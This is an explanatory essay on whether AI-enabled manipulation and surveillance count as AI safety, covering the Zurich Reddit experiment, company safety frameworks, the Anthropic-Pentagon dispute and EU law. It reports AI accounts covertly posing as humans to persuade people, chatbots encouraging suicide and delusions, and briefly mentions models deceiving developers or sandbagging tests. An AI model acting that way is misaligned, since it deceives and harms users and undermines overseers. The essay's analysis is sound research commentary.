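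The documented cases are less dramatic than the inferred ones. In 2014 researchers at Facebook reported an experiment on almost 700,000 users. People shown fewer cheerful posts used fewer positive words themselves, but the change was only about one word in a thousand. The Snowden files described a British intelligence unit that tried to discredit people and groups online. This is evidence that agencies do such things, but not that they learned how from an algorithm.

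*Rethinking cognitive security* describes a more recent case involving language models. Over four months, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI accounts post more than 1,000 comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. The accounts pretended to be human and invented life stories to suit what the AI had inferred about each person. One posed as a survivor of statutory rape. The accounts scored far higher than nearly all human commenters in the forum's points system for persuasion, and nobody detected them.

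The Zurich experiment shows that a small team can covertly influence people on a public forum without an intelligence agency's data. But users of this forum ask for arguments against their own views, so they may be unusually willing to change their minds. The experiment also tested persuasion through comments, whereas a clown attack is supposed to stop people from considering an idea at all.

The writer infers the remaining steps largely from secrecy, which creates a problem. Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the odds that a claim is true:

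Odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if it is false).

The writer says that a world in which powerful people already had this technology would look a lot like the present one, but admits that a world without it would look the same. If so, what we observe is equally probable in both cases and the likelihood ratio is 1, so someone who thought there was a 10% chance that powerful people have the technology should keep that estimate.

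The lack of a leak is weak evidence against the claim. Suppose someone starts with the writer's 70% and thinks a secret programme of this size would have had a 50% chance of being exposed by now. With no exposure, the odds fall from 7:3 to 3.5:3, or about 54%. The writer could reply that the agencies became better at keeping secrets after Snowden, but that would only justify a smaller reduction, not a higher estimate.

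The post assumes that organisations that can predict people can also control them. Its academic source, a 2014 handbook chapter by the media scholar Mark Andrejevic that it quotes at length, is more careful. Andrejevic described companies and governments using constant monitoring to predict people, track their moods and run experiments on them. Marketers and some state agencies were betting that prediction would let them control people, but Andrejevic considered this an open question.

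### Who has to prove what

Although direct evidence is lacking, the writer argues that the burden of proof should fall on anyone who claims that our minds are safe, because the necessary data and algorithms have existed for ten years. Computer security experts often reason this way. They replace the password "password" without waiting for a break-in, because they know that attackers look for such weaknesses.

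This is a good argument for cheap precautions. If covering a webcam costs $5 and has a one in 1,000 chance of preventing $10,000 of harm, the expected benefit is $10, so the cover is worth buying even for someone who thinks an attack is very unlikely. The argument does not show that governments are already carrying out attacks on a large scale, and that claim still needs its own support.

The post recommends several precautions:

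- Cover webcams, and reduce exposure to microphones and other sensors.
- Stop using social media feeds, or at least stop forming opinions from the vague impressions they leave.
- Read books and articles on paper.
- Keep phones and other smart devices out of the bedroom, and buy an ordinary clock.
- Read essays on clear thinking, which might make one's behaviour harder to predict from other people's.

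Most of these are harmless, and some people would sleep better if they followed them. Leaving social media is a loss for anyone who uses it to follow research or keep in touch with colleagues. The last item has the least support. One commenter said that such reading would not protect anyone from mind control, if mind control existed, and the writer conceded that the commenter might be right.

### Objections from readers

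Some of the best criticism of *AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks* is in its comments. One reader thought that almost nothing in the post was true. The reader pointed out that people have always been able to discredit an opinion by getting someone unpopular to express it, and that this isn't particularly effective. The reader also rejected the comparison with a "zero day", a software flaw that attackers can exploit before anyone has fixed it. Such a flaw can give an attacker total control of a computer, while junk food, which also exploits a human weakness, perhaps makes someone eat 5% more calories.

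Another commenter answered that influence can be dangerous without being total. Religions, political parties and nations have persuaded people to act against their own interests without any secret technology, and better tools could gradually strengthen such influence. This is fair, but it makes the claim much more modest. The writer later admitted to using "zero day" too freely, since the weaknesses in question are unreliable, and called the post's repeated phrase "mathematically provable" a mistake.

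Vincent Ginis, in an article published by the Brussels university VUB, identifies a different limit of the comparison. Engineers can say when someone has misused software because it has an intended function, but human thought has no agreed function, which makes it much harder to distinguish exploitation from legitimate persuasion. Ginis still sees cause for concern, because people whose beliefs have shifted often invent reasons afterwards and never notice the influence.

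Advertising provides a more practical test, since a company that could steer people's thoughts would presumably start by selling them things. One commenter noted that targeted adverts still miss most of the time. After years of use, YouTube's targeting had not even identified this person as a non-Christian. The writer replied that companies deliberately make their adverts less accurate because accurate ones frighten users away. That may sometimes be true, but then both accurate and inaccurate adverts would fit the theory. The commenter also found it implausible that companies could hide such a large gap between their public and secret systems.

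The most damaging objection uses the post's own example of a target. A sympathetic commenter thought there was about a 70% chance that someone had deliberately carried out a clown attack, but saw no evidence that such attacks were widespread or that AI companies used them. If anyone had tried to make concern about AI look ridiculous, they had failed, since the heads of the major AI companies had signed a statement that AI could threaten humanity's existence and journalists were taking the subject more seriously than before. The writer admitted to being surprised several times by how well safety organisations had done, but thought the next ten years would bring much larger changes. When asked, the writer estimated a 30% chance that attackers would heavily damage AI safety by 2033.

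Others pointed out that real clowns are common. Activists naturally mock the silliest people on the other side, without any agency arranging it. The writer agreed and argued that this makes deliberate attacks easy to hide. It also makes them hard to study, since a ridiculous supporter is no evidence of a plot. One commenter worried that if people had to become very paranoid before they could think about AI safety, many might prefer not to.

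These objections do not rule out a more ordinary danger. AI safety researchers are a small group with public profiles and political opponents, and many of them depend on a few funders, so a company or government could damage their work through lawsuits, rumours, flattery or job offers. AI could make some of this cheaper. Researchers therefore have good reason to protect confidential conversations and to check who is behind an online campaign. But climate scientists and human rights lawyers need the same protection, and few people would call protecting them climate science or law. Similarly, protecting AI safety researchers from manipulation helps their field, but this does not make every defence against manipulation part of AI safety.

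### Why the danger might spread to everyone

Steinhardt's 2026 proposal describes several ways in which people could lose control of their beliefs and actions, none of which relies on secret programmes. AI could become very good at persuasion, blackmail or producing false information, and conversations with it could make people lose touch with reality.

Many of the victims so far were already vulnerable, such as children, old people and those with mental illnesses. Some children have killed themselves after chatbots encouraged them to. But Steinhardt also describes a typical finance professional at the engineering company Arup who sent scammers $25.6 million in 15 payments. The scammers had used AI to imitate the chief financial officer and other colleagues in real time on a video call. Steinhardt adds that an investor in OpenAI appears to have suffered from delusions linked to chatbots.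 As models become more capable, Steinhardt expects them to affect more and more people, and in the worst case everyone.

One reason is that an AI system can get far more practice with people than any human can. A person speaks about 15,000 words a day, so 2.5 billion ten-word chatbot messages contain about as many words as one person speaks in 4,500 years. A system that learns from even part of that could become familiar with far more kinds of people than any therapist or salesman. Steinhardt adds that several groups would like to exploit the results, including governments that want to control their citizens, developers that want more engagement and advertisers that want more sales.

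The examples may not all spread in the same way. False evidence fooled the Arup employee, because a video call with familiar colleagues used to be good proof of who was speaking. Better forgeries could fool almost anyone, however healthy or intelligent, but companies can respond fairly easily, for instance by phoning a known number before they pay. Persuasion already works on ordinary people, though the measured effects are moderate and mostly fade. Delusions seem to be rare and severe, and a more capable chatbot might cause fewer of them if its developer trained it to challenge false beliefs.

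A commenter on Steinhardt's post described a friend who used ChatGPT for four hours a day until his anxiety about a romantic relationship passed, and then stopped on his own. The commenter attributed this more to a need for reassurance than to the AI. If so, vulnerability depends partly on what is happening in a person's life, so "the vulnerable" are not a fixed group. Suppose that in any month 2% of people are unhappy enough to be at risk. If each month's 2% were a fresh random sample, about 70% of the population would be at risk at some point within five years (1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.70). The true figure would be lower, since the same people tend to have repeated problems, but it would be well above 2%.

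Another reader disputed that people control their beliefs in the first place. Parents, friends, advertisers and political movements have always shaped what people think, and a world without such influence would be worse. This makes it harder to define what people stand to lose. The reader also suggested a standard that might be workable, which is whether people know that someone is trying to influence them and have agreed to it. By that standard, a voter who knowingly debates a political chatbot keeps control, while the people who argued with hidden AI accounts on Reddit lost some of it.

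Researchers could test whether vulnerability is spreading. Steinhardt points to an experiment in which economists paid a random group of Facebook users to stop using the site and then compared their well-being with that of other users. A similar study of chatbots could follow people for a year and measure false beliefs, dependence and contact with friends. Repeating it with each generation of models would show whether harm was reaching people who had seemed safe. One commenter warned that in a few years it could be hard to find anyone willing to live without AI for the comparison group.

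Even if the harm reached everyone, humans would not necessarily lose control over AI. Steinhardt sees a fairly direct connection between the two, because an AI that can exploit adults can also exploit children, and because protecting either group requires many of the same institutions, such as independent evaluators. The shared need for evaluators is probably the stronger reason. A team that can detect a chatbot misleading a teenager has some of the skills and access it would need to detect one misleading its developers. But the two tasks differ, because a system might behave well with every teenager and deceive only the people able to retrain it.

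## How companies, laws and researchers set the scope

Companies that build AI and governments that regulate it have to define the scope of safety, because testing rules must specify what the tests are for. Several now list manipulation as a safety risk, though they admit they are still learning how to assess it. Surveillance seldom appears on these lists. Companies mostly deal with it in contracts and terms of use, and the European Union treats it largely as a matter of fundamental rights.

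### How a risk gets onto a company's list

A frontier safety framework is a company's published rules for which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does on finding them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out an unusually explicit test for admitting a risk. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

1. *Plausible:* someone can describe a chain of causes from the capability to a severe harm.
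2. *Measurable:* OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe:* the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
4. *Net new:* nobody could have caused the harm with the tools of 2021, at least not on the same scale, at the same cost or with the same resources.
5. *Instantaneous or irremediable:* people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

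For biological weapons, for example, OpenAI tests whether a model could help a beginner make a known pathogen by asking it to solve the laboratory problems such a person would face. If the model gives enough help to reach the "High" threshold, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. The "Critical" threshold includes helping an expert create a dangerous new pathogen. At that level, the safeguards must also cover development, and OpenAI undertakes to stop developing the model further until it has worked out what they should be. A group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

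The table applies the five criteria to the two disputed topics, using the evidence from earlier sections.

| Criterion | Manipulation | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes, for example if false claims set off mass violence | Yes, for example if a regime finds and kills its opponents |
| Measurable | Partly: experiments measure changes of opinion, but not the harm that follows | Partly: tests count the people a model can identify, but not what the police do to them |
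| Severe | Only if it leads to mass death, injury or enormous losses | Only on the same condition |
| Net new | Arguable: propaganda is old, but cheap personal conversation with millions of people is not | Probably, because the cost has fallen so far |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Usually neither, since most measured effects fade | Slow to build up, but perhaps irreversible if it entrenches a regime |

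The severity criterion excludes most of what people fear from surveillance or manipulation. Criminals stole $25.6 million from Arup, and it would take about 7,800 thefts of that size to do $200 billion of damage. A government that used AI to find and imprison 5,000 critics might not meet the criterion either, unless it also killed or gravely injured them. OpenAI counts deaths, injuries and financial losses, so the lasting loss of political freedom, which many people would call a catastrophe, doesn't count by itself. OpenAI says that it set a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that it handles lesser harms by other means.

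OpenAI's wording of the fourth criterion allows for an old harm that has become much cheaper to carry out. Surveillance can therefore meet it, although people who want to keep surveillance out of AI safety often point out that it is old. Identifying people from location data, as in the Swiss experiment, is an example of such a harm.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risks in the first, trial version of its framework, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. It removed persuasion in April 2025, saying that persuasion did not fit its five criteria for severe harm, though it did not specify which ones persuasion failed. It also said that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole, that its rules for model behaviour already forbade using its products to manipulate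 political views, and that it would continue to study how persuasive its models were and investigate misuse. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, adds that the company restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying.

The last reason follows from OpenAI's definition of severe harm. On the evidence so far, a chatbot that moves opinions by 10 points and loses most of the effect within months is not close to causing thousands of deaths. The appeal to society is weaker. OpenAI's examples were its work with C2PA, an industry group that sets standards for recording where a picture or video came from, and its support for state laws on the same subject. Such records help people recognise a forged video, but they don't help a voter who already knows that an argument comes from an AI.

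The change also affected when OpenAI has to act. A tracked capability can delay a release, while a misuse investigation normally starts once people are using the model. Investigating at that stage may be enough for influence campaigns run by outsiders, which leave traces in the company's records. It is less adequate for a model that proves much more persuasive than its predecessor, because the framework would no longer require anyone to find that out before release.

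Outside reactions were mixed. Fortune (2025) reported that several people praised the clearer risk categories, while some critics singled out the removal of persuasion. In the forum commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer was "definitely not okay" with the removal. The commentary also argues, mainly about AI systems that act on their own, that a company that defends only against dangers it can describe in detail will miss the others. This argument is relevant to persuasion too, because manipulation would mostly lead to disaster slowly and indirectly. But a company can't test for a danger that nobody has described, so some version of the "plausible" and "measurable" criteria seems unavoidable.

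Thirteen months later, OpenAI brought persuasion back in a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties, including those under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. One of the four risks it lists is "harmful manipulation", which covers influence operations, election interference and other organised campaigns to manipulate the public. The framework also sets a lower threshold for severe harm, which includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

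OpenAI's legal document covers manipulation in much less detail than the other three risks. For cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, OpenAI describes three tiers of capability, with examples of what a model in each tier can do. It sets no tiers for manipulation, calls its approach "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than tests beforehand. When it published the document on 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. That framework, which the company wrote for itself in 2025, does not track manipulation.

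OpenAI has since changed its rules again, but for other reasons. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) linked the revision to Astra, a model approaching the Critical threshold for hacking. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that threshold, and the company was still applying the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, organises the safeguards by stage: OpenAI contains models during research, tests and monitors them during internal use, and guards against misuse and misalignment after release. Persuasion does not appear in any of its headings, though a campaign to manipulate voters could still come under misuse, as it could before.

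### Google's threshold for manipulation

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it announced a new "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). Google uses this term for a level of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company addresses that risk. A model reaches the manipulation level if someone could misuse it to make systematic and substantial changes to what people believe and do when they interact with it in certain high-stakes contexts, and if additional harm on a severe scale could reasonably be expected as a result.

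Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, keeps this level and describes how Google responds when a model approaches or reaches it. Google runs early warning tests and sets an alert threshold somewhat below the critical level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and write a response plan. If the model reaches the critical level, Google must review a safety case covering the remaining risk before most kinds of outside release.

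All this depends on recognising when a model has reached this level, and the definition has no numbers. It is unclear whether a shift of 12 points in a ten-minute political conversation would count as "substantial", or whether a referendum would be a high-stakes context. Google calls the level exploratory and says it may change a great deal. DeepMind's experiment with 10,101 people, described earlier, gives it a way to measure influence in politics, finance and health, but does not show how large an effect must be before it is dangerous.

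Google also treats manipulation as less urgent than weapons. It recommends the same level of security against theft for models that reach its manipulation, cyber and weapons thresholds. But it argues against more burdensome measures for manipulation, because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself. In April 2026 it added a lower set of warning levels, meant to catch significant risks before they become severe, and applied them to weapons and misaligned AI but not to manipulation.

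The threshold covers misuse, which Google's framework defines as harm caused by "threat actors". A foreign agency that used a Google model to deceive voters would be a threat actor. The definition fits poorly if a chatbot learned to flatter lonely people because its developer rewarded approval, since nobody set out to misuse it. This part of the framework therefore does little to address delusions and dependence, although Google has other rules for less severe harms.

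In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but thought the capability was too poorly understood to make a commitment about it.

### Surveillance outside the frameworks

Neither OpenAI nor Google has a category for surveillance in these documents. Google's four domains are weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, and AI research and misalignment. OpenAI also keeps a second list of capabilities it studies but doesn't yet track. That list includes nuclear threats and models that deliberately do badly in tests, but not surveillance.

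This also has a practical reason, besides the way the companies define severe harm. A framework works best when a dangerous capability is separate from the useful ones. Most customers don't need help growing a pathogen, so a developer can block it and lose little. Surveillance uses the same summarising, searching and matching that customers pay for. A model that can't combine facts about a person from 20 documents would also be of little use to a biographer or a fraud investigator. Whether the work is harmful depends on who does it, to whom and on what scale.

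A contract can specify those things, so companies have dealt with surveillance in usage policies that set out what customers may do with a model. In 2026 the largest customer objected to one of these policies.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed. By the summer of 2025, Anthropic had passed an 18-month security vetting, and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The military got versions of the model called Claude Gov, which had looser rules than those for ordinary customers. It could use them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks. But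 Anthropic's usage policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons would kill without a human decision.

In the autumn of 2025 the department wanted Claude on a new internal platform and asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept these two. For three months its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research. Meanwhile, on 9 January 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

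According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the department's spokesman said in February that it had no interest in the mass surveillance of Americans that Anthropic was forbidding, and that such surveillance was already illegal. On this view, the limit was pointless, and the real issue was whether a supplier could tell the armed forces what to do. Anthropic replied that the law had not caught up with AI. Much depends on what "lawful" covers, because, as described earlier, agencies can buy location records that they would need a warrant to demand. An agency could therefore watch many Americans without, in its own lawyers' opinion, breaking the law.

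On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei in person. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The court later pointed out that using the Act implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation implied that it was a danger to national security.

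Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that depended on it up to six months. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop all commercial dealings with Anthropic, even those unrelated to defence. Within days the Treasury, the health department and many other agencies had cut off access. The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning, Michael sent Amodei another draft of the contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

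### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two different laws. It filed one case in the district court in California and the other directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The two courts have reached opposite results.

Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic at a preliminary stage on 26 March. She ruled for Anthropic again on 27 August, on almost every claim. The law in that case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage a national security system or secretly tamper with it. Michael had written that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The court found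 that Anthropic had no technical means of doing this. The company can't see the military's prompts, and it can't alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it.

Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government weakened its own case in April, when officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos, in sensitive work only weeks after calling the company an unacceptable threat. But Lin also said that the department was free to choose another supplier, so the ruling protects a company from retaliation for defending its limits without obliging the government to accept them.

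The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it declined to suspend the designation during the case, citing the risk of judges managing military purchases during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

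The majority's concern has some basis. Michael said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had suggested the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. No commander would want to call a software company during an operation. That is a good reason to buy from another company, but a much weaker reason to treat Anthropic as a potential saboteur.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018, but that is a small sample. For now, one designation is unlawful and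 the other still stands.

### Safety, civil liberty or contract

Some of Anthropic's arguments for its limit on surveillance were about reliability. In emails, Amodei said the company's training and testing had not shown Claude to be safe for surveillance, and Anthropic thought the model might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. This is safety in the engineer's sense, because the system might do something its operator did not ask for.

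Other arguments were about liberty. Anthropic told the department that the lawmakers who wrote existing law had not foreseen how much AI would expand the government's power to watch Americans. In January, Amodei had published an essay calling for firm limits on the use of AI against citizens of democracies to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". His public refusal in February combined both kinds of argument, saying that some uses of AI could undermine democratic values and that some were beyond what the technology could do safely and reliably.

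These arguments support different limits. If Anthropic improved Claude until it never collected more records than the user requested, the reliability objection would disappear, but the surveillance would work better, which is worse for a company worried about totalitarianism. Reliability is a much more natural reason to restrict autonomous weapons, where a mistake can kill the wrong person and a better model would make fewer mistakes. The limit on surveillance makes most sense as a defence of civil liberty. ACLU and CDT (2026), two American civil liberties organisations, treated it that way when they asked the D.C. Circuit to consider how much data the government already collects and what AI could do with it. Under the broad, harm-based definition of AI safety discussed earlier, preventing harm to civil liberty would also count as safety.

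Formally, though, the limit was a contract term. In their April order, printed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026), the judges in Washington described the dispute as Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses contractually. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic could neither enforce it technically nor see directly how the department was using the model. If an analyst had asked Claude Gov to rank a million Americans by their likelihood of joining a protest, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a leak or a news report.

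The limit also protected only Americans, although an Iranian or Brazilian dissident has just as much to fear from a government that can read every message. It lasted only as long as the customer wanted the product. Hegseth's order of 9 January applied to every AI supplier, so any company that wanted the work would face the same demand. If the limit is a good one, Congress could make it binding on all agencies and suppliers, which no single company can do.

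### European and British rules

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some practices outright, and the original bans have applied since February 2025. Two of them concern manipulation. One prohibits selling or using an AI system that distorts people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, if it impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The other prohibits selling or using an AI system that exploits weaknesses arising from age, disability or poverty to distort behaviour harmfully.

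The first ban applies if manipulation is a system's aim or its effect. It is wider than Google's threshold in one respect, since it could cover a chatbot that learned harmful tricks without anybody intending it. Proving a case might be hard, because a regulator would have to show that the technique changed the user's decision, rather than an ordinary argument or the user's own wishes. In the research described earlier, researchers have had great trouble separating these influences.

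Article 5 is more specific about surveillance. It bans, among other things:

- building face-recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or from security cameras;
- inferring people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to deduce someone's political opinions, religion or sexual orientation;
- predicting that a person will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone;
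- live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes.

Under these rules, ordinary police could not run live face recognition on a crowd just to find out who had come to a protest. The Act regulates searches of recorded footage the next day but doesn't ban them. It also doesn't apply to systems that states use only for military, defence or national security purposes, which is where the American dispute arose. The Act's purpose is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so European lawmakers could ban a form of surveillance without first deciding whether it was a safety problem.

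The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is closer to the companies' own frameworks. It is voluntary and gives developers of the most capable models a way to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Surveillance isn't one of the four, though signatories must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The code seems to have had some effect, since OpenAI put manipulation back on a list in the document it wrote partly to comply with the code.

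The British government founded its AI Safety Institute after the Bletchley Park summit and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The new name is evidently a poor guide to what the institute's staff study, because its researchers led the largest set of persuasion experiments described earlier, which appeared in *Science* ten months after the change.

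The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts prepared under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has a scope much like that of the EU code. It covers manipulation but leaves privacy to other assessments.

### What AI researchers worry about

Researchers themselves seem to worry about both. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked how much concern various developments deserved over the next 30 years. The share who answered "substantial" or "extreme" was:

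| Development | Share |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI helps dangerous groups to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |

On this measure, as many researchers worried about control by authoritarian rulers as about engineered viruses, although the companies' frameworks track only the viruses. But a person can find two dangers equally concerning because one is likely and the other is terrible, and a framework that looks only for the largest harms would be right to treat them differently. About 15% of the people Grace and colleagues approached took part, and most of the respondents worked on AI in general, so they may know little about how dictatorships last. They also answered before most of the persuasion experiments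 were done. Grace and colleagues asked what deserved concern, so the survey doesn't show whether respondents would have called any of it AI safety.

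## What a wider scope would cost and gain

Someone could accept that surveillance and manipulation can lead to disaster and still oppose adding them to AI safety. The field has limited money and a weak political position, and more topics might strain both. Supporters of a wider scope reply that some of this work is badly neglected and that it would bring the field powerful allies.

### Dilution

A funder who spends $2 million on studying companion chatbots can't spend that money on studying models that deceive their developers. How much this matters depends partly on total funding. The figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a grant-making platform, add up to about $570 million given by the main funders in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. These totals include some double counting and exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. A field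 whose income triples in a year can probably take on new topics without cutting old ones. But the number of experienced researchers can't triple that quickly, so their time may be scarcer than money.

Effective altruists often compare problems by three factors:

- *Importance* is how much harm people would avoid by solving the whole problem.
- *Tractability* is how much of the problem a 1% increase in spending would solve.
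- *Neglectedness* is how large a percentage increase a given sum would buy, which is more when little money is there already.

Multiplying the three factors gives the harm that the extra money prevents. Suppose that losing control of AI could cause 1,000 units of harm and manipulative chatbots could cause 100, that in both cases 1% more spending solves 0.1% of the problem, and that a donor has $2 million to give.

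| Problem | Harm at stake | Existing spending | Increase from $2 million | Share of problem solved | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 1,000 | $1 billion | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.2 |
| Manipulative chatbots, little existing work | 100 | $20 million | 10% | 1% | 1.0 |
| Manipulative chatbots, much existing work | 100 | $500 million | 0.4% | 0.04% | 0.04 |

Manipulation, the smaller problem, is the better choice by a factor of five if existing work on chatbots amounts to $20 million, and the worse choice by the same factor if it amounts to $500 million. The other assumptions matter just as much. Someone who thinks that loss of control threatens 10,000 units of harm, or that manipulation is only a tenth as tractable, would put the money into loss of control in either case.

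Expert opinion is only a rough guide to how important a risk is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. Asked to pick the three that concerned them most over the next five years, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% the centralisation of power, and 22.1% disinformation and influence. By this measure, influence ranks close to dangers already accepted as part of AI safety.

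The same experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no new precautions. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or damage to democracy on a similar scale. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters in earlier tournaments, who used a much stricter threshold of 800 million deaths, gave chances of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. A funder who cares mainly about extinction can't rely on this survey's ranking, because a risk might often cause $100 billion in losses but almost never threaten humanity.

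### How much work already exists

Privacy has a large body of law and many people to enforce it. European data protection authorities imposed €1.15 billion in fines in 2025 (MLex, *Watchdogs issued €1.15bn in fines in 2025*, 2026). That total is a poor measure of effort, since nearly half of it came from Ireland, almost entirely through one decision against TikTok (PPC Land, *EDPB 2025 annual report*, 2026). Staff numbers are a better guide. The Irish regulator, which oversees the technology companies with European headquarters in Dublin, had 251 staff and received 11,091 new cases in a year, or about 44 per employee (Euronews, 2025). If each employee costs €100,000 a year, the Irish staff alone cost about €25 million, so privacy enforcement across the European Union probably costs hundreds of millions.

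Charities add to this. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil liberties group, spent $25.8 million in the year to June 2025, about $4 million more than it took in, according to 990finder's *Electronic Frontier Foundation Inc*. EFF's *2025 Annual Report* reports 46 briefs filed to advise courts and more than 15,000 entries in its Atlas of Surveillance, a database of technology that American police forces use.

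Privacy as a whole therefore looks more like the third row of the table than the second. But most of this money pays for complaints, lawsuits and investigations. A regulator can order a company to stop using personal data, as Ireland's did when Meta wanted to train language models on its users' posts. It is much less equipped to find out how many anonymous people a new model could identify. Few academics study this either, judging by the 27 papers on surveillance and policing in the conference count described earlier. An extra $2 million would make much more difference if spent on testing models for this ability than on privacy enforcement in general.

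Research on disinformation has become more neglected, at least in the United States. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research, began ending grants in the field. It said it would no longer prioritize misinformation research that could infringe free speech, according to The New York Times' *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (2025). The news site Indicator confirmed the loss of at least 25 misinformation grants worth $24.5 million, though researchers had already spent most of that money. It estimated the resulting funding gap at about $30 million by extrapolating from the roughly one-fifth of researchers who answered its questions.

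Health officials cancelled at least a dozen more projects on misinformation or conspiracy theories, according to *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants* (2025). Some of the lost grants covered AI and deepfake detection, and the State Department closed its unit for tracking foreign disinformation in the same month (The Star's *US anti-disinformation guardrails fall in Trump's first 100 days* (2025)). AI safety funders could fill a $30 million gap with less than 2% of what they expect to give in 2026, but they might then face the same political trouble that created the gap.

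### Party politics

*The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), an article on the news site Semafor, describes a meeting of a committee that advises the White House. One attendee worried that putting content moderation under the same heading as bioweapons would make "AI safety" a synonym for what conservatives call "woke AI". Google's Gemini had recently drawn America's founding fathers as Black, and people were discussing that failure and human extinction in the same terms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about extinction, wanted separate names for keeping AI from killing everyone and for making banks' AI lend fairly.

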